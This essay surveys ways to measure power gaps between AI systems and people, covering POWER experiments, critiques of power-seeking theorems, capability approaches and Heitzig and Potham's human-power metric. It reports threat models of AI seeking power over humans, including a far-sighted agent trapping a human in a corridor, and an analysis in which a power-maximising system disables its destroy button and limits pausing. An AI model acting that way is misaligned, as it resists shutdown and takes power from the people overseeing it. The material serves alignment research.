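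The conflict in the small grid comes partly from the reward distribution. The agents can walk through each other, so they affect each other only through the rewards, which are assigned to joint states. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards for its possible moves. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own square, neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be zero.

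In a larger experiment, Harris and simonsdsuo put the agents in a maze with 31 open squares, which gives 961 joint states, and kept their rewards independent. They then added a physical conflict by repeating the experiment with a rule that the agents can't occupy the same square, which leaves 930 joint states. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER scores.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
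|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule makes the conflict milder for short-sighted agents and worse for far-sighted ones. When two short-sighted agents stand next to each other, each loses a possible move and so has less POWER, which makes their interests coincide a little more. A far-sighted AI has the most POWER where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above roughly 0.9, which surprised Harris and simonsdsuo. Yang and colleagues later saw assistants block corridors too, though those assistants were trying to help someone else.

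These correlations indicate whether states that give the AI more POWER also tend to give the human more. They don't measure the power gap, because they wouldn't change if the AI's POWER rose by the same amount in every state. The experiments also produce a score for each agent in each state, and an analyst could subtract one agent's score from the other's to measure the gap, provided that the two scores are comparable.

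In Harris and simonsdsuo's model, the human never considers that an AI might exist, and the AI knows the human's policy perfectly. They acknowledge that this makes the model of little use when the two are uncertain about each other. The model describes a world in which AI already dominates, and they don't think it fits a transition in which humans and AI learn at similar speeds. They also warn against using correlation to measure alignment in real applications, because two agents' rewards could correlate well overall even if the AI's best states were the human's worst, and a capable AI would seek out those states.

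They describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. Their rewards are uniform, whereas real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes mattering far more than the rest. The AI's behaviour during the human's training also matters. In early tests, humans that had trained alongside a predictable AI were easier to exploit later than those that had trained alongside a random one. To let others check these effects, the team released its code as POWERplay, a Python tool that estimates and maps POWER in small worlds with one or two agents.

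### Thorstad's objections and Turner's second thoughts

The theorem has become part of a larger argument that advanced AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem isn't enough to support this conclusion. The larger argument requires many kinds of agent to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. An agent that seeks POWER merely puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. An agent can also find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. For example, most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank, even if they were sure to get away with it.

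Thorstad also objects to counting rearranged reward functions, because an agent acts on the values it has, and the rearrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. For example, suppose a person can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearranged values that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks the same holds for an AI system that has learned a reasonable amount about morality from reasonably good training.

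Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard it is to train AI systems well, which the theorem doesn't establish. So Thorstad's objection to using the count as a forecast seems right.

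*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique, included what Thorstad called the wise fool problem, which is that the theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model their minds as simple reward maximisers. Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), so their results cover a range of imperfect agents. They proved that similar tendencies appear in any decision-making process that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing a parameter such as the reward function can redirect it towards different outcomes. Thorstad replies that the step from the reward settings used in training to the goals a trained system ends up with remains a conjecture.

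Turner now partly agrees with the critics and considers it a mistake to treat a reward function as a description of what a trained system wants. Rewards adjust the system during training, strengthening some tendencies and weakening others, and the trained system needn't care about reward at all. Turner has also called the focus on optimal policies a serious error, but maintains that the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards goals they represent internally.

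These concessions weaken the theorem as a prediction more than they weaken POWER as a measure. Measuring what an agent could bring about doesn't require assuming that the agent wants reward or was trained in a particular way, because the reward functions can serve as a list of possible goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, rebuilds part of the theory without rewards at each step. He represents an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events, in which the agent cares only about the final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. Tarsney defines power in several ways and proves that each is useful for most goals, though in some cases only in a weaker sense.

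But Tarsney also proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals in this sense can rank every pair of options an agent might face. This matters for measurement because some pairs can't be ordered without knowing more about what the agent wants. The prediction that agents will pursue power is more informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That fits the tenant example, where a system controlling all 64 states would outrank Ana under every reward function, but a system controlling only four would not.

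Thorstad's remaining objection applies to measurement as much as to forecasting. Suppose that designers replace an AI system's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the system can move around in but never leave, and where it can do nothing else. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else the system could do, so by the logic of the theorem most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept this result, designers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

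Ana's 16 account settings are a small-scale version of Dreamland. An analyst can accept that she has a POWER of 16/17 and is better off than when she could get her heating repaired. To reject that number, the analyst has to claim that the settings are all equivalent for her, and the list of states and the transitions between them don't show whether they are.

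## The options a person really has: capability sets and how to rank them

If Ana's account settings are all equivalent, the evidence has to come from her life, not from the list of states. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued for judging how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. He criticised two common measures, how much people have and how satisfied they are.

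Resources are a poor measure of a person's options because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Sen compares two people with equal resources, one of whom has a disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), the disabled person may be worse off in two ways. Her wheelchair takes her only to places with wheelchair access, and paying for it leaves her less money for everything else.

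Satisfaction is a poor measure because people get used to hardship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of very sick people who sincerely say their health is fine. Either measure could miss what happens to Ana. Her income stays the same, she gains an online account, and after a year or two she may stop expecting the office to listen.

Observing what people achieve isn't enough either. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the person who is fasting could eat. Sen therefore distinguishes a *functioning*, something a person does or is, from a *capability*, a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A legal right alone doesn't give someone a capability. A woman with the right to vote can't really vote if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. If the AI system happens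 to select the outcome Ana wants, her functionings are the same as they were with the clerk, but she can no longer get any other outcome.

### From goods to a capability set

In 1985 Sen wrote down the steps that lead from having things to living in a certain way. Let *x* be the bundle of goods a person has, and let c(*x*) be the characteristics of those goods. A bicycle, for example, has the characteristic of providing transport, whoever owns it. The person uses these characteristics in some way, *f*, and ends up with a list of functionings, *b*:

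*b* = *f*(c(*x*))

She can choose among the bundles in a set *X*, such as everything she can afford, and among the ways of using them in a set *F*. Her *capability set* contains every list of functionings within her reach:

*Q* = {*b* : *b* = *f*(c(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X*}

Each element of *Q* is a whole way of living. If a tenant can afford either heating or a dentist but not both, *Q* contains a life with heating and a life with dental care, but no life with both. An analyst who checked for heating and dental care separately would overstate what the tenant can do.

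*Conversion factors* determine how a person can use goods. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, distinguish personal factors such as reading skills, social factors such as discriminatory norms, and environmental factors such as climate. A bicycle is much more useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths nearly everywhere, than in a desert.

An AI system can enter this model in two places. Ana's online account is a good, so it belongs in *x*. The system that decides what happens to her flat is a social conversion factor, because it determines what she can achieve by sending a request. A landlord who boasts about tenants' new tools is describing only *x* and leaving out whether the same software has made their requests useless.

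Some philosophers count only valuable doings and beings as capabilities, while others include harmful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a study of domestic violence, where researchers have to ask whether husbands are able to commit it. Researchers studying power over other people also need the broader definition, because they want to record abilities such as a landlord's ability to evict people at will. Whether an AI system can have capabilities in Sen's sense is a separate question.

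### Sen and Nussbaum on lists

Someone still has to decide which functionings matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone up to some threshold. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Using her list would settle Ana's case quickly, because a working boiler bears on bodily health and a say over the lease bears on control over one's environment, but nothing on the list covers how a tenancy record looks.

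Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities. He thinks the people concerned should choose them through public reasoning and democratic procedures, and that a philosopher's list would pre-empt that choice. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) notes that if people fail to agree, there is no set of capabilities to measure, and critics can fairly call the approach impractical.

Sen replies that people can often agree on a comparison without agreeing on the weights behind it. Suppose four people think that a unit of literacy is worth 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as much as a unit of health. All four would still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. The same approach helps with POWER, where Ana ranks above the AI system only if the settings matter more than 0.68 times as much as the outcomes. Tenants whose weights ranged from zero to a half would all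 rank the system above Ana, despite disagreeing about how much the settings matter.

### How three mild axioms lead to counting

Even when everyone agrees on what is in two option sets, they may not agree on which offers more freedom. The comparison is easy if one set contains the other. For other cases, Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

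- **No-choice situations are equal.** A set containing only *a* offers as much freedom as a set containing only *b*.
- **More is better.** A set containing *a* and *b* offers more freedom than a set containing only *a*.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

They also assume that the ranking is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. They prove that the only ranking that meets these requirements is the one that ranks sets by how many options they contain.

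{*a*} and {*b*} rank equally because neither offers a choice. Independence lets us add *c* to both, so {*a*, *c*} ranks equally with {*b*, *c*}. Similarly, {*c*} ranks equally with {*d*}, and adding *b* to both shows that {*b*, *c*} ranks equally with {*b*, *d*}. So {*a*, *c*} ranks equally with {*b*, *d*}, even though they share no options. Swapping one option at a time in this way can turn any set into any other of the same size, so all sets of the same size rank equally. {*a*, *b*} ranks above {*a*}, and adding *c* to both shows that {*a*, *b*, *c*} ranks above {*a*, *c*}. Every extra option improves a set in this way, so a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

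This also matters for empowerment, which in a world without noise is the logarithm of such a count. Using empowerment there means accepting all three axioms and the result that Ana's 16 settings rank above the clerk's four outcomes.

Pattanaik and Xu saw their theorem as a warning against counting. They called counting a "naive principle", and *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) confirms that Pattanaik and Xu found it too naive. Each axiom looks harmless on its own, so the theorem shows how easily a reasonable person could become committed to counting.

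In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) traces the problem to the axiom about no-choice situations, which treats all options as interchangeable. He keeps that axiom but weakens the other two, so that an extra option may add nothing and two unequal sets may become equal once both have grown. The only rankings that then satisfy all three axioms count options up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. This doesn't solve the problem in the clerk example, because Ana's two stages tie if the ceiling is four or lower, and the settings still rank higher if it is above four.

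Sen rejects the axiom about no-choice situations. He would rather walk home than hop home on one leg, so he thinks it absurd to say that being allowed only to hop gives him as much freedom as being allowed only to walk. He also points out that eradicating malaria improves the capability of people in an area without giving them more options.

Jones and Sugden, whose proof Barberà and colleagues reproduce, found that the axiom is inconsistent with two other plausible ideas. The first is that adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would like it best, and the second is that adding an option leaves freedom unchanged if no reasonable person would. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop} by the first idea, {hop} offers as much as {walk} by the axiom, and {walk} offers as much as {walk, hop} by the second idea.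 So {walk, hop} would offer more freedom than itself, which is impossible.

Near-duplicate options are a problem for independence. Suppose one commuter can only take a red bus and another can only take a train. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If both can now also take a blue bus on the same route as the red one, independence requires them to remain equally free, although the second commuter can choose between a bus and a train while the first can only choose the colour of the bus.

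### Alternatives to counting

One response to near-duplicates is to compare sets by how widely their options range, as *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) does. A second bus then adds little, and a train adds more. But the analyst must decide how to measure difference. Ana's 16 settings would span a wide range if compared as database entries, but no range if compared by what happens to her flat.

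Another response is to count only the options that matter. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. To compare two sets, they pool the options, find which are essential in the pooled set, and see which original set contains more of them. If every option is always essential, this method just counts the options in each set.

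The rule's rankings can form a cycle. Suppose a car makes passes for three bus routes pointless but doesn't replace a library card or a museum card. The three bus passes beat the two cards by three essential options to two. The two cards beat the car by two to one. But the car beats the three bus passes by one to zero, because none of the passes is essential once the car is available. No scores for these three sets can match all three comparisons, so the rule can't in general provide a score for measuring a power gap.

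Economists usually avoid the problem by valuing a set only by its best option. This works well if we know what the person wants and care only about what she gets. But it implies that a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer loses nothing if her society closes every other profession to her. Foster uses this example to argue that the other professions have value because the graduate may not yet know what she will want.

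His own proposal, *effective freedom*, starts with a list of preferences that the person might turn out to have. Set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B if, under every preference on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. A offers strictly more if its best option is also better than B's under at least one preference.

Preferences can agree about which set of options is better even when they disagree about the individual options. Foster imagines a film fan, Kamala, who wants dance scenes on some nights and fight scenes on others, and who ranks four films in exactly opposite orders in the two moods. In either mood, she would rather choose between the films ranked first and last than between the middle two, because the first pair includes her favourite.

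Foster's rule assumes that Kamala knows her mood before she picks a film. Sen proposed a stricter rule that makes sense if she has to pick first. It ranks set A at least as high as set B only if a single option in A is at least as good as every option in B under every preference. It can't rank Kamala's two pairs of films, since no film suits both moods.

Which sets effective freedom can rank depends heavily on the list of preferences. If the list contains only one preference, Foster's rule ranks sets by their best option. If it contains every logically possible preference, A ranks above B only when A contains every option in B and at least one more. The list could contain the preferences Ana might come to have or, as Jones and Sugden suggest, those a reasonable person might have in her position.

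### The clerk or the settings?

To apply these rules to Ana, we assume that with the clerk her record always has the default setting, so she can reach four states in stage one and 16 in stage two.

| Rule | Which stage gives Ana more freedom? |
|---|---|
| Counting options | Stage two, by 16 to 4 |
| Best option, if she wants only the outcome the system selects | Neither |
| Best option, if she wants only some other outcome | Stage one |
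| Effective freedom, with all preferences that look only at the four outcomes | Stage one |
| Effective freedom, with every possible preference | No ranking |

Foster also measures effective freedom by counting the options that a set *effectively* includes. A set effectively includes an option if, under each preference on the list, it contains something at least as good. If the preferences depend only on outcomes, the clerk effectively gives Ana all 64 states, because she can get whichever outcome she prefers. In stage two she effectively has only the 16 states with the system's chosen outcome. Under the same list of preferences, the system effectively has all 64 because it can select any outcome.

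This seems like the right answer, but even a faint interest in how the record looks can reverse it. Suppose the list also includes people who care about the outcome first and use the settings only to break ties. One of them may want the outcome the system selects and a setting other than the default. Stage two is slightly better for that person, while stage one is better for people who want other outcomes, so effective freedom no longer ranks the two stages. If the list contains every preference of this kind, Foster's number still ranks them, but the scores go back to 4 for the clerk and 16 for the settings.

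Kenneth Arrow's 1995 version is much less sensitive to this. Arrow wanted a measure of freedom that could rank any two sets, so he gave each possible preference a probability and a numerical utility function. A set's score is the utility of its best option, averaged over the preferences. For a choice an agent makes only once, this is the same calculation as POWER, which Turner and colleagues defined in 2021. Ana's scores of 4/5 and 1/2 are therefore also her scores on Arrow's measure, and a faint interest in the settings no longer reverses the result. However, Arrow's measure requires someone to specify how strong and how likely each preference is.

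The capability literature includes measures closely related to both empowerment and POWER, and its formulas add less than one might expect. Its more distinctive contribution is that analysts must justify including an option or a preference, and identify which conversion factors put an option out of reach.

These rules also share a limitation that matters for AI. They treat each option as either open or closed, which doesn't fit an option that depends on a careless clerk who does the wrong thing one time in ten. Foster suggests letting an option belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. He conjectures that suitable versions of the counting axioms would then rank sets by the sum of some increasing function of these degrees. If each degree is a chance of success, Heitzig and Potham's measure has this form, since it raises each attainment probability to a power and adds up the results.

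The other limitation is that a person's options can depend on what other people do. Barberà and colleagues credit Basu with pointing out that even a shopper's budget may not show what she can get, because in a small market her attempt to buy something else could change the prices. They knew of no published work on how to rank a player's freedom across different games. Van Hees handles a simpler case by taking the ratio of the options other people permit to all those that are technically feasible. If we consider only the outcomes, this ratio falls from 1 to 1/4 for Ana, because the office could still arrange all four but its system allows only one. Unlike a plain count, the ratio distinguishes a repair that the landlord's system withholds from one that nobody could make.

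### A formal model of benefit and harm

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use capability sets to define when an AI system benefits or wrongs someone. They write a person's functionings as *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), where *s* describes her society and *c* her own characteristics, such as her eyesight. (In Sen's formula, *c* refers to the characteristics of goods.) An interaction with an AI system can change her resources, her characteristics or her society, and so replace her capability set *Q* with another, *Q*′. This can happen to someone who never uses the system, such as a job-seeker who doesn't know that a program rejected her application.

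London and Heidari evaluate the new set by a social minimum and by the person's own values. For the minimum, they rate each way of living on basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and set a threshold for each capability. The ways of living that reach every threshold make up her *real freedom*, *Q*\*. Her own values can have several dimensions, such as career and family, that she may be unwilling to trade off. One way of living is therefore better than another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A way of living in *Q* is one of her *maximal life plans* if no other in *Q* is better.

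London and Heidari consider an interaction morally permissible only if it meets two conditions. A person who could live above all the thresholds before the interaction must still be able to afterwards. And for each of that person's maximal life plans, the new capability set must contain a life that is at least as good by the person's own values. London and Heidari also distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones, which improve a person's basic capabilities or maximal life plans. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone gives most users only a weak benefit. If the landlord had kept the clerk and added the 16 settings, Ana would have received a weak benefit at most.

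Replacing the clerk violates the second condition if Ana's best life needs an outcome that the system never selects. It also violates the first if, for example, she can't get her heating repaired any other way and the cold endangers her health. But if the system always selects the outcome she values most, her best life is still available and she may still be above every threshold, so the conditions can both hold even though she has lost every alternative. Like ranking sets by their best option, the second condition ignores the loss of other options.

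London and Heidari could still object to this arrangement. They treat their two conditions as necessary, not sufficient, and they define *domination* as a relationship in which someone can get a person to do what they want, whatever her values are. Other wrongs in their model differ in method or motive. A deceiver hides or misrepresents an option, and a coercer threatens to make the person worse off. A paternalist imposes what they think is good for her, and an exploiter seeks material gain for themselves or a third party. These distinctions would help an investigator explain how Ana lost her options, but anyone who monitored only the two conditions could miss the loss.

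The model doesn't produce a score, and London and Heidari warn against using it to automate ethical compliance. It also describes only the person's options, not the AI system's, so it can show that she has lost something but not how far she is behind the system.

### What researchers have measured so far

London and Heidari note that earlier work applying the capability approach to AI mostly argued without a formal model. Ratti and Graves offer practical guidance for auditors of medical AI. They think auditors should examine how conversion factors affect what a tool does for people. Other researchers have begun to collect data.

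Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied how 12 people used a specialised chatbot, ChatGPT and Google Search for information about sexual and reproductive health. They asked whether each tool was accurate and easy to use, and also whether it helped people make informed decisions and act on them. The same features, including tone and how a tool presented its sources, expanded some participants' capabilities and constrained others'. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it does show that an average could hide opposite effects.

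*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models notice conversion factors. It contains 400 requests for help from fictional people who can't use the obvious solution and don't say why. In one, a PhD student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that overlooks the ban might tell her to apply for an emergency visa. People familiar with the regions concerned correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of a random sample of 200 requests.

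Fifteen models answered every request, and one of them, Gemini-3.5-Flash, also scored all the answers from 1 to 5. All 15 scored lower for giving advice the person could follow than for understanding the situation, by 24% on average. The drop was 5% for GPT-6.1-Sol, the best performer, and 28% to 37% for the four weakest models. No model averaged more than 3.1 for the safety of its advice.

The 24% figure needs some caution because it puts understanding and feasibility on the same scale, and a 4 for one isn't obviously as good as a 4 for the other. The test also measures only how well the models give advice, without following real people to see whether the advice left them with more options.

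*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) comes closer to computing capability sets, though only for simulated people. In its model of homelessness policy, resources and conversion factors, including legal norms, determine which actions are possible for each person, and the person's goals determine which of these they take. A modeller can change a legal norm and see which actions become possible or impossible, even if nobody in the simulation takes them. An analyst would need the same information about Ana, but the modeller has it only because somebody wrote the simulation's rules.

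## Goal attainment summed over possible goals: Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

An AI system that plans ahead needs a *world model*, which, much like the rules of a simulation, predicts what may follow from each action. Heitzig and Potham propose that such a system use its world model to calculate how many goals each person around it could attain, and favour actions that keep those numbers high. They take from Sen the idea that power is a real ability to attain things. But they want to avoid the list of basic capabilities that London and Heidari's model needs, because they think such a list is hard to compile and requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people.

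Heitzig and Potham (2025) set out a first version of the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their 2026 paper keeps the core formula, derives it from axioms and changes some of its surrounding assumptions.

### The chance of attaining a goal

The system doesn't try to find out what Ana wants. It needs a *goal family*, which is a list of goals she might have, and a model of how she would act if she had each one. Her attainment probability C(*s*, *g*) for goal *g* in state *s* follows from three rules:

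- C = 1 if the goal is already met in *s*.
- C = 0 if everything has ended without the goal being met.
- Otherwise C(*s*, *g*) = γ × E[C(*s*′, *g*)], where *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is the discount factor.

The system works backwards from the end. Suppose again that each request for a repair succeeds half the time, that Ana can ask three times, and that γ = 0.9. With one request left, C is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. With two left, it is 0.9 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 0.45), or about 0.65. With three left, it is about 0.74, the same figure as before.

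Ana's own mistakes lower the average. If she fills in the wrong form one time in ten, her C for a repair is at most 0.9, even if the clerk makes no mistakes. The behaviour model can also include her habits, the social norms she follows and what she expects of others. Individual power therefore reflects a person's skill as well as her position, whereas POWER in its standard form leaves skill out. But two analysts with different opinions of tenants will give the same tenant different scores.

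Heitzig and Potham list six axioms for C, but these don't fully determine it. They allow the system to transform the probabilities before averaging them and to transform the average afterwards. The authors say they chose the simplest option.

### From many goals to one number

*Individual power* combines the attainment probabilities:

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*, *g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goal family and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Seven axioms lead to this formula.

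*Neutrality* means that individual power may depend on how attainable the goals are, but not on which goals they are. Power must also rise smoothly with each attainment probability. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations can't affect which ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal can't change power. Heitzig and Potham use a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu to prove that any measure meeting these four requirements must sum an increasing function *f*(C) over the goals, with *f*(0) = 0, and perhaps rescale the total.

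*Reliability preference* requires power to rise when one goal becomes less attainable and an already more attainable goal gains by the same amount. Chances of 0.9 and 0.1 must therefore give more power than chances of 0.6 and 0.4, so *f* must curve upwards.

*Delay invariance* requires rankings to stay the same if all attainment probabilities shrink by the same factor, as they would if everything took one step longer. Only power functions C^ζ meet this requirement, and ζ must be greater than 1 because the function curves upward.

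*Composition additivity* requires a person's power over two unrelated parts of life, taken together, to equal the sum of their power over each. If Ana has a 0.5 chance of getting a repair and an independent 0.8 chance of getting a library book, she has a 0.4 chance of getting both. Because the chances multiply, the sums over possible goals multiply too, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

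If every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. In this case, neutrality plays the same role as Pattanaik and Xu's axiom about no-choice situations, because it makes all goals interchangeable.

The formula differs from a count of outcomes when attainment is uncertain. With ζ = 2, someone who can get either of two outcomes for sure has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, while someone who can try for any of four outcomes but succeeds only half the time has log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

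This preference for reliability can be hard to accept. A person who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0 bits. A person who can aim for either of two outcomes and succeeds half the time has log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit, so she ranks below someone with no choice.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 mainly because of a symmetry. With *k* possible outcomes, a person who can bring about any of them has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance selects each outcome equally often whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ *k* bits. They interpret the second case as chance having all the power, and think its score should be as far below zero as the score for full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2. This is a neat convention, but it doesn't show how much reliability people would give up for more choice.

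### The tenant's score

For Ana, the goal family contains the four outcomes and ζ = 2. We ignore the small discount for a single step. The table also includes a variant with an unreliable clerk, where each request works half the time and otherwise changes nothing.

| Whose power | Sum of C² | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, with the clerk | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
| Ana, with the AI system | 1 | 0 bits |
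| The AI system | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
| Ana, with the unreliable clerk | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 0 bits |

The AI system is 2 bits ahead of Ana on this measure, and her 16 account settings don't raise her score because no goal in the family involves them.

Scoring the AI system extends Heitzig and Potham's method, since they measure only human power and the system in their model has no goals of this kind. The 2 bits describe what the system could attain if it pursued each outcome in turn. Its actual policy selects the same outcome every time, so modelling its real behaviour, as the formula does for Ana, would give it 0 bits.

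The tie between the second and last rows is also awkward, because Ana can at least try for the repair with the unreliable clerk, while the AI system ignores her. The tie depends on choosing ζ = 2. Her score with the unreliable clerk is 2 − ζ bits, so any smaller ζ would put that case ahead. If she can ask the clerk up to three times, each attainment probability rises to 7/8 and her score at ζ = 2 rises to 1.6 bits.

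These scores also omit *coverage*, Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state belong to some goal. Coverage guarantees that a person always attains at least one goal, so her power can't be negative. In Ana's case, it would make "nothing has changed yet" a goal and add 1 to every sum. She would have 2.3 bits with the clerk and 1 bit with the AI system, so the ranking would stay the same. Heitzig and Potham also drop coverage when they compare their measure with empowerment in a one-step world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it because they want to know what an observer can learn from a person's pursuit of a goal, and a goal that is met before anyone acts makes that question trivial.

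### From one person to many

The bystander experiments showed that an assistant that looks after one person's power can damage another's. Yang and colleagues also describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. A system that affects many people therefore needs a rule for weighing their power.

Heitzig and Potham's rule for *present aggregate power* is

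P(*s*) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule protects the least powerful. Suppose ξ = 1. Two tenants with 2 bits each have an aggregate of −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the aggregate is −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09 bits, although the total number of bits is the same.

Several of the axioms behind this rule resemble those for individual power, while others reflect a concern about disempowerment. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the aggregate, as long as the stronger person remains at least as powerful as the weaker one. Adding an all-powerful person must leave the aggregate unchanged. There must also be some loss of power to one person that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset.

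A corollary makes that last idea precise. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to 0, losing her last two-way choice, while *k* others start with 1 bit each. If *k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others can make up for her loss. With ξ = 1, this holds when there is one other person. Before the change, the two people contribute 1/2 each to the sum. Afterwards she contributes 1 and the other person still contributes more than zero, so the sum rises above 1 and the aggregate falls.

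This protection weakens as the number of other people grows. With ξ = 1 and two other people, a gain of slightly more than one bit each is enough to outweigh the loss. In a building with 101 tenants, the aggregate would rise if one tenant lost her only choice and the other hundred gained 0.015 bits each. To ensure that no gain to the others, however large, could outweigh her loss, ξ would have to be at least 6.7. Heitzig and Potham expect some readers to find their aversion to inequality extreme, but at ξ = 1 it still allows one tenant to lose her only choice for a tiny benefit to the others.

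The aggregate is also a poor way to compare groups of different sizes. Adding a third tenant with 2 bits would lower it from 1 bit to 0.42, even though nobody had lost anything.

The system also has to plan ahead, so Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P at future times, discounting later ones, and then average over possible futures. Their axioms allow the measure to reward, penalize or ignore uneven power over time, and likewise risk. Heitzig and Potham penalize both so that the system avoids sharp drops and uncertainty. The result, *L*, is the long-term aggregate power that the system tries to increase.

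### What the system would do

The system maximises *L* only *softly*, meaning that it usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The parameter β*ᵣ* controls how often. If β*ᵣ* = 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and a system that strictly maximised the measure could sacrifice those aspects entirely. They then work out what a softly maximising system would do in several small models.

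**It would offer limited menus.** Suppose a person chooses from *k* items, each of which meets a different goal. A number β describes how well she chooses, with β = 0 meaning that she picks at random. She selects the item she wants with probability *e*^β/(*e*^β + *k* − 1), which falls as the menu grows. Her power is greatest when

*k* ≈ (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six items and gives her 1.09 bits. Two items would give her 0.63 bits and twenty would give her 0.65. A system that maximised empowerment would add items without limit, because empowerment does not account for mistakes. But the figure of six depends on each additional item being as tempting a mistake as the last, and a person who can sort or search the menu might do well with a much longer one.

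The system would ask a person to confirm her choice. Suppose she wants one of two tasks done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the system starts again whenever her answers disagree. Each question takes one step, with γ = 0.99. If the system obeys at once, her attainment probability is 0.891 for either task. One confirmation raises it to 0.964, but a second lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the system asks for only one. This calculation assumes that the system takes into account only her present power. If it also took into account her later power, it would have a reason to keep asking, because an irreversible choice that she hasn't yet made still counts as an option.

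**The system would make binding commitments.** In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with two buttons and two tasks. If the system labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a person who never presses the wrong one has 1 bit of power. If the system just does one of the tasks, she has 0 bits. If it secretly decides what each button does, she has to guess, and her power is log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. In the 2026 paper, they prove a more general result for one perfectly rational person who is unsure what the system will do. Committing to its best plan in advance is at least as good for the system as following the same plan without telling her.

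**The system would usually allow people to pause it, but not to destroy it.** A pause button gives a person an extra option, and pressing it removes the system's help temporarily, while destroying the system removes that help permanently. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the person has a power of 100 with the system's help and 90 without it. The system disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to use it. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she pauses it is below about 1 in 11 at each step.

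Heitzig and Potham describe the 100 and the 90 as individual power, which they measure in bits, but their calculation treats the figures as effective numbers of attainable goals, as the 2025 version did. If the help added ten bits of power, it would multiply the person's attainable goals by about a thousand. With the simplest values for the other parameters, the threshold would then fall from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000.

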